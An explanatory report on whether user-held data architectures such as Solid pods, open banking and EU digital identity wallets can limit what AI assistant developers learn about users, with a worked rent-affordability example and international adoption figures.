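# Can user-held data architectures limit what AI assistant developers learn?

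## What is a user-held data architecture, and what could it limit?

A user-held data architecture is any system in which access to data about a person depends on that person's permission or on a store they control. Most online services, such as those run by banks, shops and social networks, instead keep customer records on the company's own machines, and the company chooses, within the law, which other firms see them. Customers can ask for a copy or object to particular uses, but the company runs the system and sets its defaults. *Mapping the landscape of data intermediaries*, a survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), traces the idea of moving that control to the individual to a 1995 paper and lists later names for it, including personal data stores, data wallets and personal information management systems.

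General AI assistants such as ChatGPT have made the matter more pressing, because an assistant can say more about a person's affairs when it can read their messages, calendar or bank account. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier expects a good assistant to need closer access to a person's life than an email provider or a phone has. The company that builds and runs the assistant (the assistant developer) could learn a great deal through that access. A user-held architecture appeals to people who want the individual to decide how much the developer learns.

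### Strict and loose forms

In the strict form, the person controls the store where the data is kept. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the standard picture in its *Personal Information Management Systems* (2020), where individuals are the "holders" of their information, keep it in secure local or online storage, and share it when and with whom they choose. The best-known example is Solid, a set of technical rules from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web. A Solid user keeps data in a personal store called a pod, and each app requests access to particular items there. Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, writing in July 2025 for Inrupt, the company that develops Solid commercially, imagine a patient who gives her cardiologist access only to her heart records, and only until treatment ends.

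Storing data with the user does not by itself prevent copies from leaving. *Personal Information Management Systems* (Janssen and Singh, 2022) explains that in many of these systems, the outside firm's computation runs inside the user's store and only the result leaves. In others, the JRC notes, the data itself is sent to the firm. A person could therefore own a pod and still give a complete copy of its contents to every app that requested access.

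In the loose form, the organisation that first collected the data, called the data holder, keeps it and releases it to a recipient with the person's permission. Under open banking rules or contracts, for example, a bank keeps a customer's account data and shares it with another firm when the customer asks.

The two forms differ less for bank data than they seem to. A person can keep her diary or photographs solely in her own store, but a bank needs a record of what it paid out on her behalf, so any bank statements in her pod are always a second copy. The EDPS similarly concedes that where the law dictates how long an organisation keeps data, as with tax declarations, a user's "control" is limited to seeing how the organisation handles the data and checking that it is accurate.

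### Three models

*Data Portability Revisited*, a law journal article by Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), sorts the field by who ends up with the data and the computing. Its categories don't match the strict and loose forms, and it calls only one category "user-held".

Fenwick and colleagues find the consent and opt-out model in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and in California's privacy law. Companies hold the data, and individuals may ask for a copy, have it sent to a competitor, or opt out of some uses. The copy usually arrives as a file that only a programmer could use, and the individual has nowhere to put it. If every service exchanges data with every other, *n* services need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, which is 3 for three services, 21 for seven, and 3,160 for the eighty that Fenwick and colleagues suggest an ordinary consumer might use. Each connection is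 another place where a breach could occur. Few services would link to all the others, so the figure is an upper limit. A firm in the middle is attractive because a single hub would need only eighty connections. Open banking comes closest to this model, and in the United States it has acquired such hubs.

Fenwick and colleagues describe an enterprise-centric model, which gives individuals a data store but builds it around the needs of organisations. They include in it Gaia-X, a French and German government project for sharing industrial data, and Solid's pods. Their examples are a BBC trial, which let selected users gather their viewing and listening history in a pod so that the BBC could tailor its suggestions, and a Flemish government scheme to give citizens pods for dealing with public offices. They object that each organisation may create its own pod for the same person, which multiplies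 the copies, and that data in a pod is accessible by default. The second objection looks overstated. It rests on a 2023 article by Osmar Olivo, who writes in the passage they quote that people can revoke access to most classes of data, with exceptions for legal compliance. Schneier and Ottenheimer describe the same technology as letting the user set every permission.

In the human-centric model, which Fenwick and colleagues prefer, each person has a private data environment that gathers records from many sources. Data there is private by default. Apps, including AI assistants, run inside that environment, and an outside app that wants a copy of the data must first ask and justify the request. Fenwick and colleagues argue that personal data has become part of who people are, so a qualified right to request copies is too weak. They add that when a service provider processes the data, the provider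 captures the value, and that an app developer who never receives the data avoids much of the burden of privacy compliance.

The argument from identity supports stronger rights in general, and a legal ban on certain uses would satisfy it as well as a private store would. The argument that bears on assistant developers is the practical one, that a company cannot keep data it never receives. This holds only while the assistant runs on the user's side. Once an outside app gets permission to copy the data, the user is in roughly the same position as under open banking. Paulius Jurcys, who co-wrote the article, also co-founded Prifina, a firm that builds this kind of software, and the article cites Prifina as its example of the model.

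### One question about rent

Suppose a woman in the United States splits the rent with her partner and asks an AI assistant whether she can afford a more expensive apartment. She takes home $5,000 a month, pays $1,500 as her half of the rent and spends $2,700 on everything else, which leaves $800. If her share of the rent rose by $300, she would have $500 left. The assistant can answer most of her question using those three totals and the new rent. With the bank records behind the totals, the assistant's developer can do four separate things: read them to answer her, keep them, infer other facts from them, and train models on them.

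ChatGPT has been able to read American subscribers' bank data since May 2026, when OpenAI let them connect their accounts. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), the assistant can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers. It cannot move money. The sample questions in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* (2026) include whether the user can afford a lower-paying job, which requires much the same calculation as the renter's question. If she connects her accounts, OpenAI's systems process her individual payments, although three totals would have been enough. A user-held architecture has the most control at this step because it governs access. She could refuse, connect only some of her accounts or, in a system that allowed it, release only the totals.

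A system could answer from the renter's records without keeping them, but ChatGPT keeps them. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT syncs account data automatically, and if she disconnects her bank, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. The conversation, with her pay and rent written out in the answer, stays in her history until she deletes it. ChatGPT can also save "financial memories", which are short notes for later conversations. One of OpenAI's examples of something to tell it is that the user splits the rent with a partner. Under the general rules in OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not automatically delete memories either. So after the renter disconnects her bank, ChatGPT can still hold the most informative summary of her finances.

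From the renter's payments, an assistant might infer facts that appear in no bank record, such as that she has changed jobs, that she sees a therapist, or that her partner's half of the rent tends to arrive late. In a milder example from OpenAI's launch post, the assistant reviews a little over three months of spending, identifies dining as a category that drifts, judges the groceries normal and proposes cuts worth about $705 a month. An assistant can also infer a lot without any bank connection. The programmer Simon Willison, whose findings Schneier reprinted in 2025, used a prompt that made ChatGPT print the summary it had drawn from his past chats. It included his home town, his fondness for pelicans, his experiments with cocktails and his habit of checking figures against other sources. This is one heavy user's profile, but it came entirely from conversation. Even if the renter locked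 her bank records away, she could still type her salary into the chat box, and revoking access does not delete conclusions the developer has already stored.

The records may also be used for training, which adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers to all users. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and the same setting covers conversations about connected accounts. If the renter has left the setting on, OpenAI may train on her question and the reply that sets out her finances. Opting out covers only new conversations, and even after she opts out, OpenAI may train on the whole exchange if she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

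A developer can learn facts about one person, such as that a woman earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 in rent. It can also learn patterns, such as that people asking about rent tend to forget the deposit and the utility bills, and it could pick these up from thousands of conversations without being able to name anyone in them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* relies on this distinction. The company says it trains models to build skills such as reasoning, and does not use training data to build profiles of individuals. OpenAI also says its models keep no copies of what they train on, yet it removes duplicates from the training data to reduce the risk that a model will repeat it, so the distinction is not perfectly clean. The woman's permission can matter a good deal to what a developer knows about her, but much less to the patterns, which the developer can learn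 from other users, the public web and data it obtains from partners. Her own records also reveal things about people who shared nothing, such as her partner (a data externality).

### Two rival claims

Supporters claim that these architectures constrain developers. Schneier, who discloses that he works on Solid at Inrupt, proposes separating personal data stores from the AI systems that use them. He argues that building AI and securing data take different expertise, and that each could then improve on its own. Users would have detailed control over access, see who had read their data, and correct mistakes. But he also wants the store to feed many different AI models, and he expects a good assistant to need training on everything its user does. His proposal is more about who controls access to data and who can check its use than about how much a developer learns. Under his scheme, the renter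 might have far better control yet disclose more than she does today, when she can choose to type only three numbers.

Janssen and Singh report a more basic criticism, that these systems rely on individuals to manage their own privacy by reading notices and giving consent. Critics say this fails when companies know more and have more power than the people consenting. For example, a renter who wants an answer before someone else takes the flat will probably press "allow".

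The rival claim is that these architectures mainly strengthen intermediaries, the firms that stand between data holders, users and recipients. Macey and Awrey (2022) argue this in *The Promise and Perils of Open Finance*, using American banking as their example. The United States has more than 10,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions and had no common technical standard for sharing their data, so a few companies, called data aggregators, built the links between banks and apps. As an aggregator grows, it spreads its costs over more customers. Each bank it connects makes it more useful to apps, and each app makes it more useful to banks. The best programmers also prefer to build on the most successful aggregator. Macey and Awrey therefore expect open finance to increase competition among financial firms at first and to concentrate power in aggregators later. By their count, Plaid,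 the largest aggregator, already linked more than 9,000 American banks and over 4,000 financial technology firms. OpenAI, which uses Plaid for its bank connections, now gives figures of more than 12,000 institutions and over 9,000 apps and services. The growth fits the prediction, although the two counts may not cover the same countries and neither measures Plaid's market share.

Both claims could be true. If an aggregator passed the renter's monthly totals to OpenAI but withheld the individual payments, it would constrain OpenAI, and its control over the data would also give it power over the company. But if OpenAI still ended up holding and inferring as much about her as it would have otherwise, Plaid would gain another customer it could charge without limiting what OpenAI learns. An assistant developer might also become the intermediary itself. OpenAI wants ChatGPT, working with the financial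 software company Intuit, to take a user from a credit card recommendation to a submitted application, which would place the assistant between the customer and the lender.

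## What happens to data when a user shares it?

How much a user-held architecture can limit a developer depends partly on how many copies of the data each permission creates and who can delete them. The renter's question is a simple case to trace. We will assume for now that she banks in Britain, where banks and apps follow one published standard. She still takes in $5,000 a month and spends $4,200, leaving $800.

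### Through open banking

A user asks a budgeting app whether she can afford a more expensive apartment, and the app offers to look at her bank account. The *Account and Transaction API Profile* describes the next steps. It is published by Open Banking, the body that maintains the British open banking standard. An API is an interface through which one company's software requests data from another's.

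The app shows her which data it is requesting. When she agrees, the app's server contacts the bank and registers a "consent", which lists the kinds of data the app may read. The consent can also set an expiry date and limit how far back the transactions go. The bank replies with a reference number, but it has not yet confirmed with her that she agreed.

The app then redirects her to the bank with the reference number. She logs in on the bank's own page, so the app never handles her password. The bank shows her the request, and she chooses which accounts it applies to. She has to accept or reject the list of data as a whole, and the bank is not allowed to shorten it for her. If she accepts, the bank returns her to the app with a code, which the app's server exchanges for an access token.

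The token lets the app call the bank's interface. The app's first call fetches the list of accounts she picked, and later calls fetch balances or transactions. The bank must reject any call that goes beyond what she consented to. Each successful call puts a new copy of some of her records on another company's machines.

The size of that copy depends on what the app requested. The standard has separate permissions for balances, money coming in and money going out, but none for a monthly total. Transactions come in a detailed version and a basic one, which leaves out the merchant, the payment description and the other party's account details. Open Banking notes that the detailed fields may identify a "silent party", such as the renter's partner, who did not agree to share data. As long as she isn't also moving money into savings, the basic version would be enough to answer her question, because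 money in minus money out gives $800 whichever payments are rent. An app that sorts her spending into groceries and dining would want the detailed version. In its guidelines, Open Banking tells apps to request only the information their service requires, but each app decides what service it offers.

The time limit on consent is loose, because the expiry date is optional and a consent can run indefinitely. Open Banking's *FCA updates guidance on 90-day Strong Customer Authentication* (2022) covers a rule change by the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, that made apps responsible for reconfirming consent with their customers at least every 90 days. An app that gets no answer must stop reading the customer's data. But under Open Banking's *AIS Consent Dashboard* (2025), the app need not tell the bank that a customer has reconfirmed, and the bank may not check. Open Banking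 also advises apps to request a long-lived token, which spares customers a fresh login at the bank every 90 days. If an app kept reading data without reconfirmation, its token would presumably still work.

Many apps don't connect to banks themselves. The British standard lets the firm that holds the token act as a broker, or aggregator, for others, as Plaid does for ChatGPT in the United States. The aggregator stores a copy of the renter's records and passes them to the app, which stores another, so the bank, the aggregator and the app all hold her payments. A saved summary, like ChatGPT's financial memories, would be a further copy.

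### With a password

Screen scraping collects the same records without any of these mechanisms. The customer types her bank username and password into an app or an aggregator's form, and the firm's software logs in as her and copies the figures from the pages the bank shows her.

When a bank customer gives a firm her password, the firm's software can open any page that she can, which may include far more than her transactions. The bank may not be able to tell the firm from the customer, in which case it cannot block the firm without also blocking her. The firm's access does not expire, and to end it she has to change her password, which also cuts off every other app that uses it. Access tokens are a clear improvement because they limit what a firm can read and let the customer cut off one firm at a time. But once a firm has read her records, it has the same kind of copy as a firm that used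 her password.

### Through a Solid pod

In Solid, either the bank writes the renter's statements to her pod or she uploads them, so a second copy exists before any app reads them.

Somebody also has to run the server that holds the pod. Users can host their pods anywhere they choose, according to Schneier and Ottenheimer's *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*. They could use a computer at home, but most would probably choose a company or a public body, as citizens do in the Flemish scheme. A commenter on the essay expected this, arguing that ordinary users can't be relied on to do continuous technical administration. The host's server has to find the requested item, check the rule on it and send the contents, so in an ordinary set-up the host can read what the pod contains, much as an email provider can read email. The renter could encrypt her files before uploading them, but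 then every app would need her key, and the server could do little with the files except store them.

She identifies herself with a WebID, a web address that stands for a person and lets other software recognise her. Apps and AI agents can have WebIDs too. Each file or folder in the pod has its own access rule, which can be as simple as Schneier and Ottenheimer's example, "Alice can read this document". To get her figures, the budgeting app sends a request to the file's address with proof of who is asking. The server checks the request against the rule and either returns the contents or refuses.

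These rules can be much more specific than the bank permissions. The renter could make a file containing three numbers (her pay, her rent and her other spending) and let the app read only that. British banks don't offer this through their standard interface, because the least an app can request about her spending is a list of payments. Someone still has to write the file and keep it up to date. In *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, Spadea, Carta and colleagues propose that software next to the pod do that work. The software identifies the subject of a question and retrieves only the relevant facts, so a question about money doesn't pull in health records.

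When the server returns the file, the app has its own copy. That copy is on the renter's phone if the app runs there, or on the developer's servers if the app is a cloud assistant.

Counted this way, Solid doesn't reduce the number of places that hold her records. The bank and the app have them under both open banking and Solid, and the third copy is with a pod host instead of an aggregator. With Solid, though, she chooses the host and can decide how little the app gets.

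### After she withdraws permission

The renter in Britain can end the app's access through the app or through her bank. If she does it in the app, the app must stop reading her data at once and tell the bank to cancel the consent as soon as it practically can. If she does it at the bank, the bank revokes the token, which is safer if she no longer trusts the app. In Solid, she edits the access rule, and the app's next request fails.

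Withdrawing consent limits only future reading. Bud, an intermediary that connects customers' bank accounts on behalf of other firms, warns in *Revoking consent and deleting data* that revoking a customer's consent doesn't delete anything and that its clients can still see past transactions. Deletion is a separate procedure. Open Banking's guidelines require the app to tell a departing customer what will happen to the data it already has, and to delete what it no longer needs "where appropriate". Open Banking's *Off Boarding & Data Erasure* (2026) treats erasure as a matter of data protection law, separate from withdrawing consent, and cautions that most of a customer's rights under that law are qualified.

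A user who shares bank data through an aggregator such as Plaid has to make more than one request to have it deleted. Customers can delete an account through Plaid Portal, and Plaid then removes its copy and stops sending new data, but it tells them to contact each connected app about the copies held there. Even after a deletion, Plaid may keep minimal information for security and compliance. Removing a bank account from Google Pay deletes Google's copy of the transaction history, according to Google's *Manage your accounts linked with Plaid (US only)*, but Plaid continues to store data for accounts the user has linked to other companies' services.

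An app can also end a connection and keep documents it made earlier. Programmers who use Plaid can generate "asset reports" from a customer's accounts. According to Plaid's instructions, reproduced on the documentation site docs.rs in *plaid 9.0.1*, cutting the connection leaves existing reports accessible until the programmer removes them separately. At some banks, the ended connection may still appear as active in the customer's list of permissions, so the list isn't a reliable guide to who can still read her account.

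| Holder | Open banking through an aggregator | Solid |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Its own full records | Its own full records |
| Aggregator | Records it has already collected, unless it deletes them | Usually not involved |
| Pod host | Not involved | Everything the user keeps in the pod |
| App | Records it has already received, unless it deletes them | Items it has already read, unless it deletes them |

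Bahrain Open Banking's *Consent Management* requires an app to delete all of a customer's data once she revokes consent. This rule is stricter than the British one, but it still relies on the app to comply, and the bank cannot see whether it has.

Some services avoid the problem by never building up a store of data. The French AI company Mistral has connectors that query a person's email or calendar live each time its assistant needs something. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a connector* explains that these leave no lasting copy to delete. Mistral's connectors for file services such as Google Drive instead build an index of the chosen files on its servers, and the index stays when an individual user disconnects, although the user sees much the same kind of button in both cases.

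How much withdrawing access protects a user depends on how quickly the data goes out of date. The renter's balance is out of date within days, so an app that loses access soon has no current record of how much money she has. A record of payments to a therapist reveals just as much two years later.

### Who may read, and what they do next

Both systems can enforce access control, which determines who may read a piece of data, but not usage control, which would determine what the reader does with it afterwards, such as how long they keep it, whom they pass it to and whether they train a model on it. A bank or a pod server stores the data on its own machine, so its software can refuse to send it. It runs no software on the recipient's machines, so it can't control how the data is used after sending it.

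A British app must show the customer, on its dashboard, the purpose for which it uses her data. But the consent that the app registers with the bank has fields only for the kinds of data and the dates, so the bank never receives the purpose. If the app told a customer that it wanted her transactions for budgeting and then trained a model on them, its messages with the bank would be the same as if it had used the transactions only for budgeting.

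Spadea and colleagues aim to close some of this gap with a design for Solid in which each consent is a machine-readable record naming the agent, the data and the purpose. For example, a financial assistant could have access to selected facts, such as income or credit history, for budgeting advice. They also argue for "policy-carrying data", which stores the rules for use alongside the data so that an agent can check them as it works. This would help a careful developer avoid mistakes and give an auditor a definite standard to compare with the developer's behaviour. However, a developer that ignored the rules would still have the data, and Spadea and colleagues say only that the agent loses further access when a user withdraws consent. They also haven't demonstrated the whole design. They tested their model-training methods before fully integrating them with Solid, and they leave live trials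 to future work.

Limiting both access to data and its use requires either an enforced law or a system in which the developer never receives the data in readable form, for instance because the model runs in sealed hardware or on the user's own device. Sending much less data can also help.

### Proving a single fact

A credential wallet takes that last approach. An issuer, such as a government office or a university, gives a person a digitally signed statement about herself, which she keeps in an app on her phone. When someone needs to check a fact, the app sends that fact with proof that the issuer vouched for it, and the recipient can verify the proof without contacting the issuer. A shop that sells alcohol could learn that she is over 18 without learning her birthday.

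The European Union has made this design law, and its Digital Identity Wallet will be the biggest test of it. The German government's *Frequently asked questions* describes how the German version will work. Data stays on the user's phone. Before requesting data, a company must state in a public register what it will request and for what purpose. When a request arrives, the wallet checks who sent it and whether it exceeds what the company registered. The user then sees what data is requested and approves or declines. She must do this for every request, because Germany has no plans to allow standing permission. The wallet keeps a log she can read, and the issuer of a credential doesn't learn where she uses it.

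The registration step makes it harder for a recipient to ask for too much than in open banking, where the app writes its own list and the customer must accept all of it or none. One feature of the wallet also comes close to usage control. The proof works only with the user's authorisation for that transaction, so a company that receives it can't present it to another company as if it were the holder. The company could still pass on the fact it proves. The German government expects recipients to extract the data they are sent and, where necessary, store it, so a wallet also leaves a copy, though a very small one.

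For the renter, the useful credential would be an income band. Suppose her employer signed a statement that she takes home between $4,500 and $5,500 a month, and she gave it to an assistant along with her own figure of $4,200 for monthly spending. She would have between $300 and $1,300 left now, and between nothing and $1,000 if her rent rose by $300. The assistant could tell her that she could cover the higher rent, but not whether she would have any cushion, which is probably what she wanted to know. The band would be enough for a landlord who only needs to know that she earns above some minimum. Wallets suit yes-or-no questions like the landlord's, but advice tends to need the exact figures.

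The rollout of the EU Digital Identity Wallet is late. The law entered into force on 20 May 2024, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), explains that each member state must offer at least one wallet within 24 months of the detailed rules that followed. The first of those rules took effect on 24 December 2024, so the deadline is 24 December 2026.

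A round of compatibility tests produced warning signs in the spring, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. Of 570 tests between participants' systems, 74% succeeded, compared with 44% of 101 tests against the open-source model version of the wallet. Fewer than a quarter of the 27 member states took part with a wallet app of their own.

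By mid-September only three countries had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania launched its wallet, ROWallet, at about that time. Germany plans to release its app in early 2027. Estonia, which has long experience with digital identity, announced its tender for a supplier only in May 2026 and thought signing a contract could take about a year.

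In early December a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, went further and said that practically no country would meet the deadline. According to the same report, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), the Commission was still working on the requirements for certifying wallets. That may explain why Ozols was more pessimistic than Euronews' count suggested, since a country can release an app before it is certified for use across the EU. RIA said that three countries had applied for official approval by May, and it expected them to have certified wallets by the end of the year.

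Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the wallets are coming before their safeguards are ready, and that a system meant to protect privacy could make Europeans easier to track.

Public services must accept the wallets from the end of 2026, and some private firms, in fields such as banking and telecoms, must do so from the end of 2027. Proof of the renter's income band will take longer to arrive. Germany expects to start with identity data, the driving licence, and the social security and pension cards. Private companies may also issue credentials, so an employer or a bank could one day sign a statement of her income if it had a reason to.

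## How many people use open banking and personal data stores?

A user-held architecture can only change what a developer learns about the people who use it. Several countries now have tens of millions of open banking sign-ups, though the official totals usually overstate how many people have signed up. In Britain, roughly half the total comes from people making payments, who share little of their financial history. Governments and large organisations have backed Solid pods and similar stores, but these have few known users.

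### Britain

Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard, collects monthly figures from the nine largest banking groups, which the competition regulator ordered to open their accounts. Open Banking Limited's *Adoption Analysis* gives 13.3 million active users in March 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. A customer counts as active if an app used their data connection that month or they made at least one open banking payment. This excludes dormant sign-ups, which makes the British series stricter than most.

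The total reached 16.56 million in November 2025, as Open Banking Limited (2026) announced on the scheme's eighth anniversary. Its *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026), published in March, gives 17.51 million. Open Banking Limited's newest total, for June 2026, is 18.81 million. That was 4.2% lower than in May, so the May total must have been about 19.6 million. Open Banking Limited gave no reason for the fall, and one month is too short to show a change of trend.

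These are counts of connections, and one person can have several. Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* explains that the organisation cannot recognise the same customer at two bank brands. A woman who links her Halifax and Lloyds accounts to one budgeting app counts twice, although the same group owns both banks. If she links one account to three apps, she probably counts once, so the total is also a poor guide to how many companies hold copies of customers' records. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* (2026) notes that Open Banking Limited has often called these connections "users". The counts also miss connections at banks outside the nine groups, which don't report, but this error is smaller. Payment industry data in the *Adoption Analysis* suggest that these banks add about 15% to the number of open banking payments.

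Open Banking Limited equated its 13.3 million with 18.4% of the people and small businesses that have online access to a current account. This implies a base of about 72 million, far more than the roughly 55 million adults in the country, so the base must consist largely of accounts. Open Banking Limited expected a quarter of these accounts, or about 18 million, to be active in the first half of 2026. The total passed 18 million in the spring, so the forecast was about right. In *2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users*, Joachim (2025) used the July 2025 total to claim that nearly one in three British adults uses open banking. That share is best read as an upper limit.

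### Payments and data sharing

The British total combines payments and data sharing, which reveal very different amounts about a customer. In a payment, a firm asks the bank to move a sum and the customer approves it, so the firm learns about that one transfer. In data sharing, the firm can read balances and past transactions for as long as the permission lasts. An assistant developer would learn much about a person's life only from data sharing.

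Data sharing was the main use at first, accounting for 75% of users in 2021, according to Joachim, a data scientist at Open Banking Limited. Payments overtook it in the middle of 2023, and by July 2025 payment users made up 55% of the 15.1 million total. The remaining 45%, or 6.8 million connections, shared data only. The *Adoption Analysis* adds that around 1.5% of customers use both services. If that means 1.5% of all accounts, about another million connections shared data, for a total of nearly 8 million. In a later review, Joachim found that the two groups grew at almost the same rate in 2025, 35% for data sharing and 36% for payments. If the same split held in June 2026, there would be between 8.5 and 10 million data-sharing connections.

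Apps read these connections often. In September 2026 the banks answered 2.92 billion requests from other firms' software, including 2.30 billion for account data and 169 million for payments. There were about 9 million data-sharing connections, so each averaged some 250 account-data requests a month, or eight a day. An app may send separate requests for the list of accounts, the balance and the transactions, so it probably refreshes a customer's records less often than that. The average also includes both lenders that check once and accounting software that checks all day. Even so, a typical recipient seems to get regular updates on someone's finances, which is more than it would need to answer a single question like the renter's.

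Growth in data sharing levelled off in 2022 and 2023, and Money Dashboard, a well-known budgeting app, closed in October 2023. Growth later resumed, and Open Banking Limited thinks this may be partly because Apple began showing British bank balances in its Wallet app in September 2023.

### Other countries

South Korea has the largest published total relative to its population. Its MyData scheme, which started in January 2022, lets a licensed firm gather a customer's records from banks, insurers, card companies and others. Financial News' *"We Will Ease Regulations on AI Adoption"... FSC Releases MyData Development Plan* (2026) reports that 189.99 million "people" had used it by July 2026, at 57 firms. South Korea has about 52 million people, so the total must be sign-ups, and one person can sign up with several firms.

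The number of Koreans behind those sign-ups is harder to find. Asia Economy's *"My Assets at a Glance" MyData 2.0 Service Launches* gives 165.31 million sign-ups for May 2025, an average of 3.5 services for each Korean aged 14 or over. Those figures imply about 47 million people, roughly everyone of that age, so the average includes people who never joined. The payment company Kakao Pay alone had over 20 million MyData subscribers, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Pay Surpasses 20 Million Domestic MyData Subscribers for the First Time*, so the number of people who have signed up at least once probably lies between 20 and 47 million. In the country's separate open banking service, removing duplicates cut 40.96 million sign-ups in 2020 to 20.32 million people, according to Kim's *72% of Economically Active Population Use Open Banking*.

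Sign-up totals also overstate how many people use the service. In late 2022, when MyData had 54.8 million sign-ups, a survey by the Hana financial group's research arm found that only about three in ten subscribers were using it. Fewer than half had linked a financial institution, and seven in ten of those had linked only one or two. Sim's *One Year Since Launch, Successful Growth* quotes an office worker who had expected investment advice but got coupon alerts from coffee shops and cinemas. The survey is four years old, and the share of active users may have risen since, but the official total still counts people who signed up for a coupon and never came back.

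India, Brazil and Australia each count something different. In India, licensed account aggregators carry encrypted records between financial institutions and are not allowed to read them. The finance ministry announced in September 2025 that 2.2 billion accounts were able to share data this way and that about 112 million users had linked theirs. The first number measures availability and is about twenty times the second. Brazil's open finance scheme, which the central bank regulates, had about 62 million active consents in January 2025. A Brazilian who sends records from two banks to a third gives two consents, so that total also exceeds the number of people.

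Australia's Consumer Data Right gives customers a legal right to have their bank share their data with an accredited firm, and the government later extended it to energy companies. A 2024 review for the Australian Banking Association found that 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023. The association's members pay for the system and had an interest in showing that it was poor value, but even if the true share were several times higher, Australia would still be far behind Britain.

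| System | What the total counts | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, open banking | Connections used in the month, per bank brand | 18.81 million | June 2026 |
| South Korea, MyData | Sign-ups, several per person | 189.99 million | July 2026 |
| India, account aggregators | Users who have linked an account | About 112 million | September 2025 |
| Brazil, open finance | Active consents, several per person | About 62 million | January 2025 |
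| Australia, Consumer Data Right | Share of bank customers with active sharing | 0.31% | End of 2023 |

The rows can't be ranked because they count different things. The British total counts only connections that someone used in that month, but it includes people who only made payments. The Brazilian and Australian figures count live permissions. The South Korean and Indian figures count sign-ups or linked accounts, even if they haven't been used recently.

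### Personal data stores

The largest pod project is in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The Flemish government set up a public data company, Athumi, to run it with software from Inrupt. In a newspaper column from about late 2024, Parmy Olson described the project as a rollout to 7 million citizens. That is about the entire population of Flanders, so it is the number of people the government means to offer a pod to. Olson also reported that five Belgian hospitals had begun storing information about patient visits in pods. A hospital can write to a patient's pod without the patient opening it, so even the number of pods containing data could overstate the number of users.

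The other projects are smaller. The BBC's trial was open only to selected users. Mydex, a British community interest company founded in 2007, has worked mostly through public services and charities, which offer its stores to the people they help. Digi.me, another British firm, began as a tool for backing up social media posts and grew into a personal store for health, financial and other records. In 2017 it merged with Personal, an American company that had offered private data vaults since 2011. None of these projects seems to have published a monthly count of active users like the British open banking series.

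Two of the best-funded personal data stores closed, even though Google and Microsoft, which ran them, had money, engineers and a way to reach the public. Google Health let people collect their medical records in one account and share them with services they chose. Google closed it at the start of 2012, after saying it had not had the broad effect the company hoped for. Microsoft's HealthVault, which did much the same, lasted until November 2019.

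One personal data store that did spread widely is the Health app, which Apple has included on iPhones since 2014. It keeps step counts, heart rates and other readings on the phone, and other apps need the user's permission to read each kind. It fits the definition of a personal data store as well as a Solid pod does, although Apple wrote the software and sets the rules for the apps. As in Flanders, far more people have the store than have deliberately put anything in it, but many fitness apps use it.

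### Why open banking spread further

The most obvious difference between open banking and pods is legal. British regulators ordered nine banking groups to answer requests from authorised apps in a common format and without charge. Nobody has ordered shops, hospitals and social networks to keep a customer's pod up to date. The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest. It requires the largest platforms to give users continuous access to their data, but it doesn't require anyone to send the data to a pod.

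Legal duty can't be the whole explanation, though. Australian banks have been under a similar duty since 2020, but hardly any of their customers shared data. In the United States, aggregators such as Plaid connected thousands of banks to apps without any such duty, partly by logging in with customers' passwords. A duty on data holders makes the data available at a predictable cost, but people still need a reason to share it.

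There is stronger evidence that having a ready use drives adoption. British growth in payments came from tasks that people already had to do. Ecospend, which handles open banking payments for the British tax authority, processed 1.3 million tax payments in January 2025, a little over 5% of all open banking payments that month. Small businesses took up data sharing early because it fed their accounting software, and consumers have only recently caught up. The Payments Association expects merchants and government payments to drive further growth more than consumer demand, because merchants gain from lower fees and faster settlement. The head of Open Banking Limited says people use the system "sometimes without even realising". The British total is therefore weak evidence that people want control over their data, since most of them wanted to pay a bill.

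In February 2026, MyData firms in South Korea began requesting lower interest rates on a customer's behalf, after the customer had consented once. Banks received 2.679 million requests for lower rates in the first half of 2026, up 77% from 1.513 million in the previous six months, according to Financial News. Some of the rise may have other causes, such as changes in interest rates, but the bank federation's figures fit the timing of the new service. The scheme and the data were much the same as for the coupon alerts of 2022, and the difference was that customers could now save money.

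Money Dashboard's closure supports the same conclusion. The company offered people a free overview of their spending, roughly what a pod full of bank statements would offer, and at least in its case that was not enough to stay in business.

App makers also have more reason to build on open banking than on pods, though the advantage is smaller than one might expect. A British app can follow one standard and reach customers of all nine banking groups on the day it launches. A developer who builds for Solid reaches only people who have pods, and people have little reason to get a pod until there are apps for it. The developer also gives up the advantage of being the only company that holds the customer's history. But having many users does not make open banking an easy business. According to Open Banking Limited's *OBL Impact Report 7* (2025), 33 providers left the British market after 2022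 and 23 joined it. The report counted 145 providers with a live service. Open Banking Limited counted 140 in August 2026, although connections had risen by around 40%. South Korea had 69 MyData providers in February 2024, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Introduces a Plan for MyData 2.0 in Financial Services* (2024), and has 57 now. Some of the firms that left may have merged with others, but in both countries users seem to be gathering at fewer companies.

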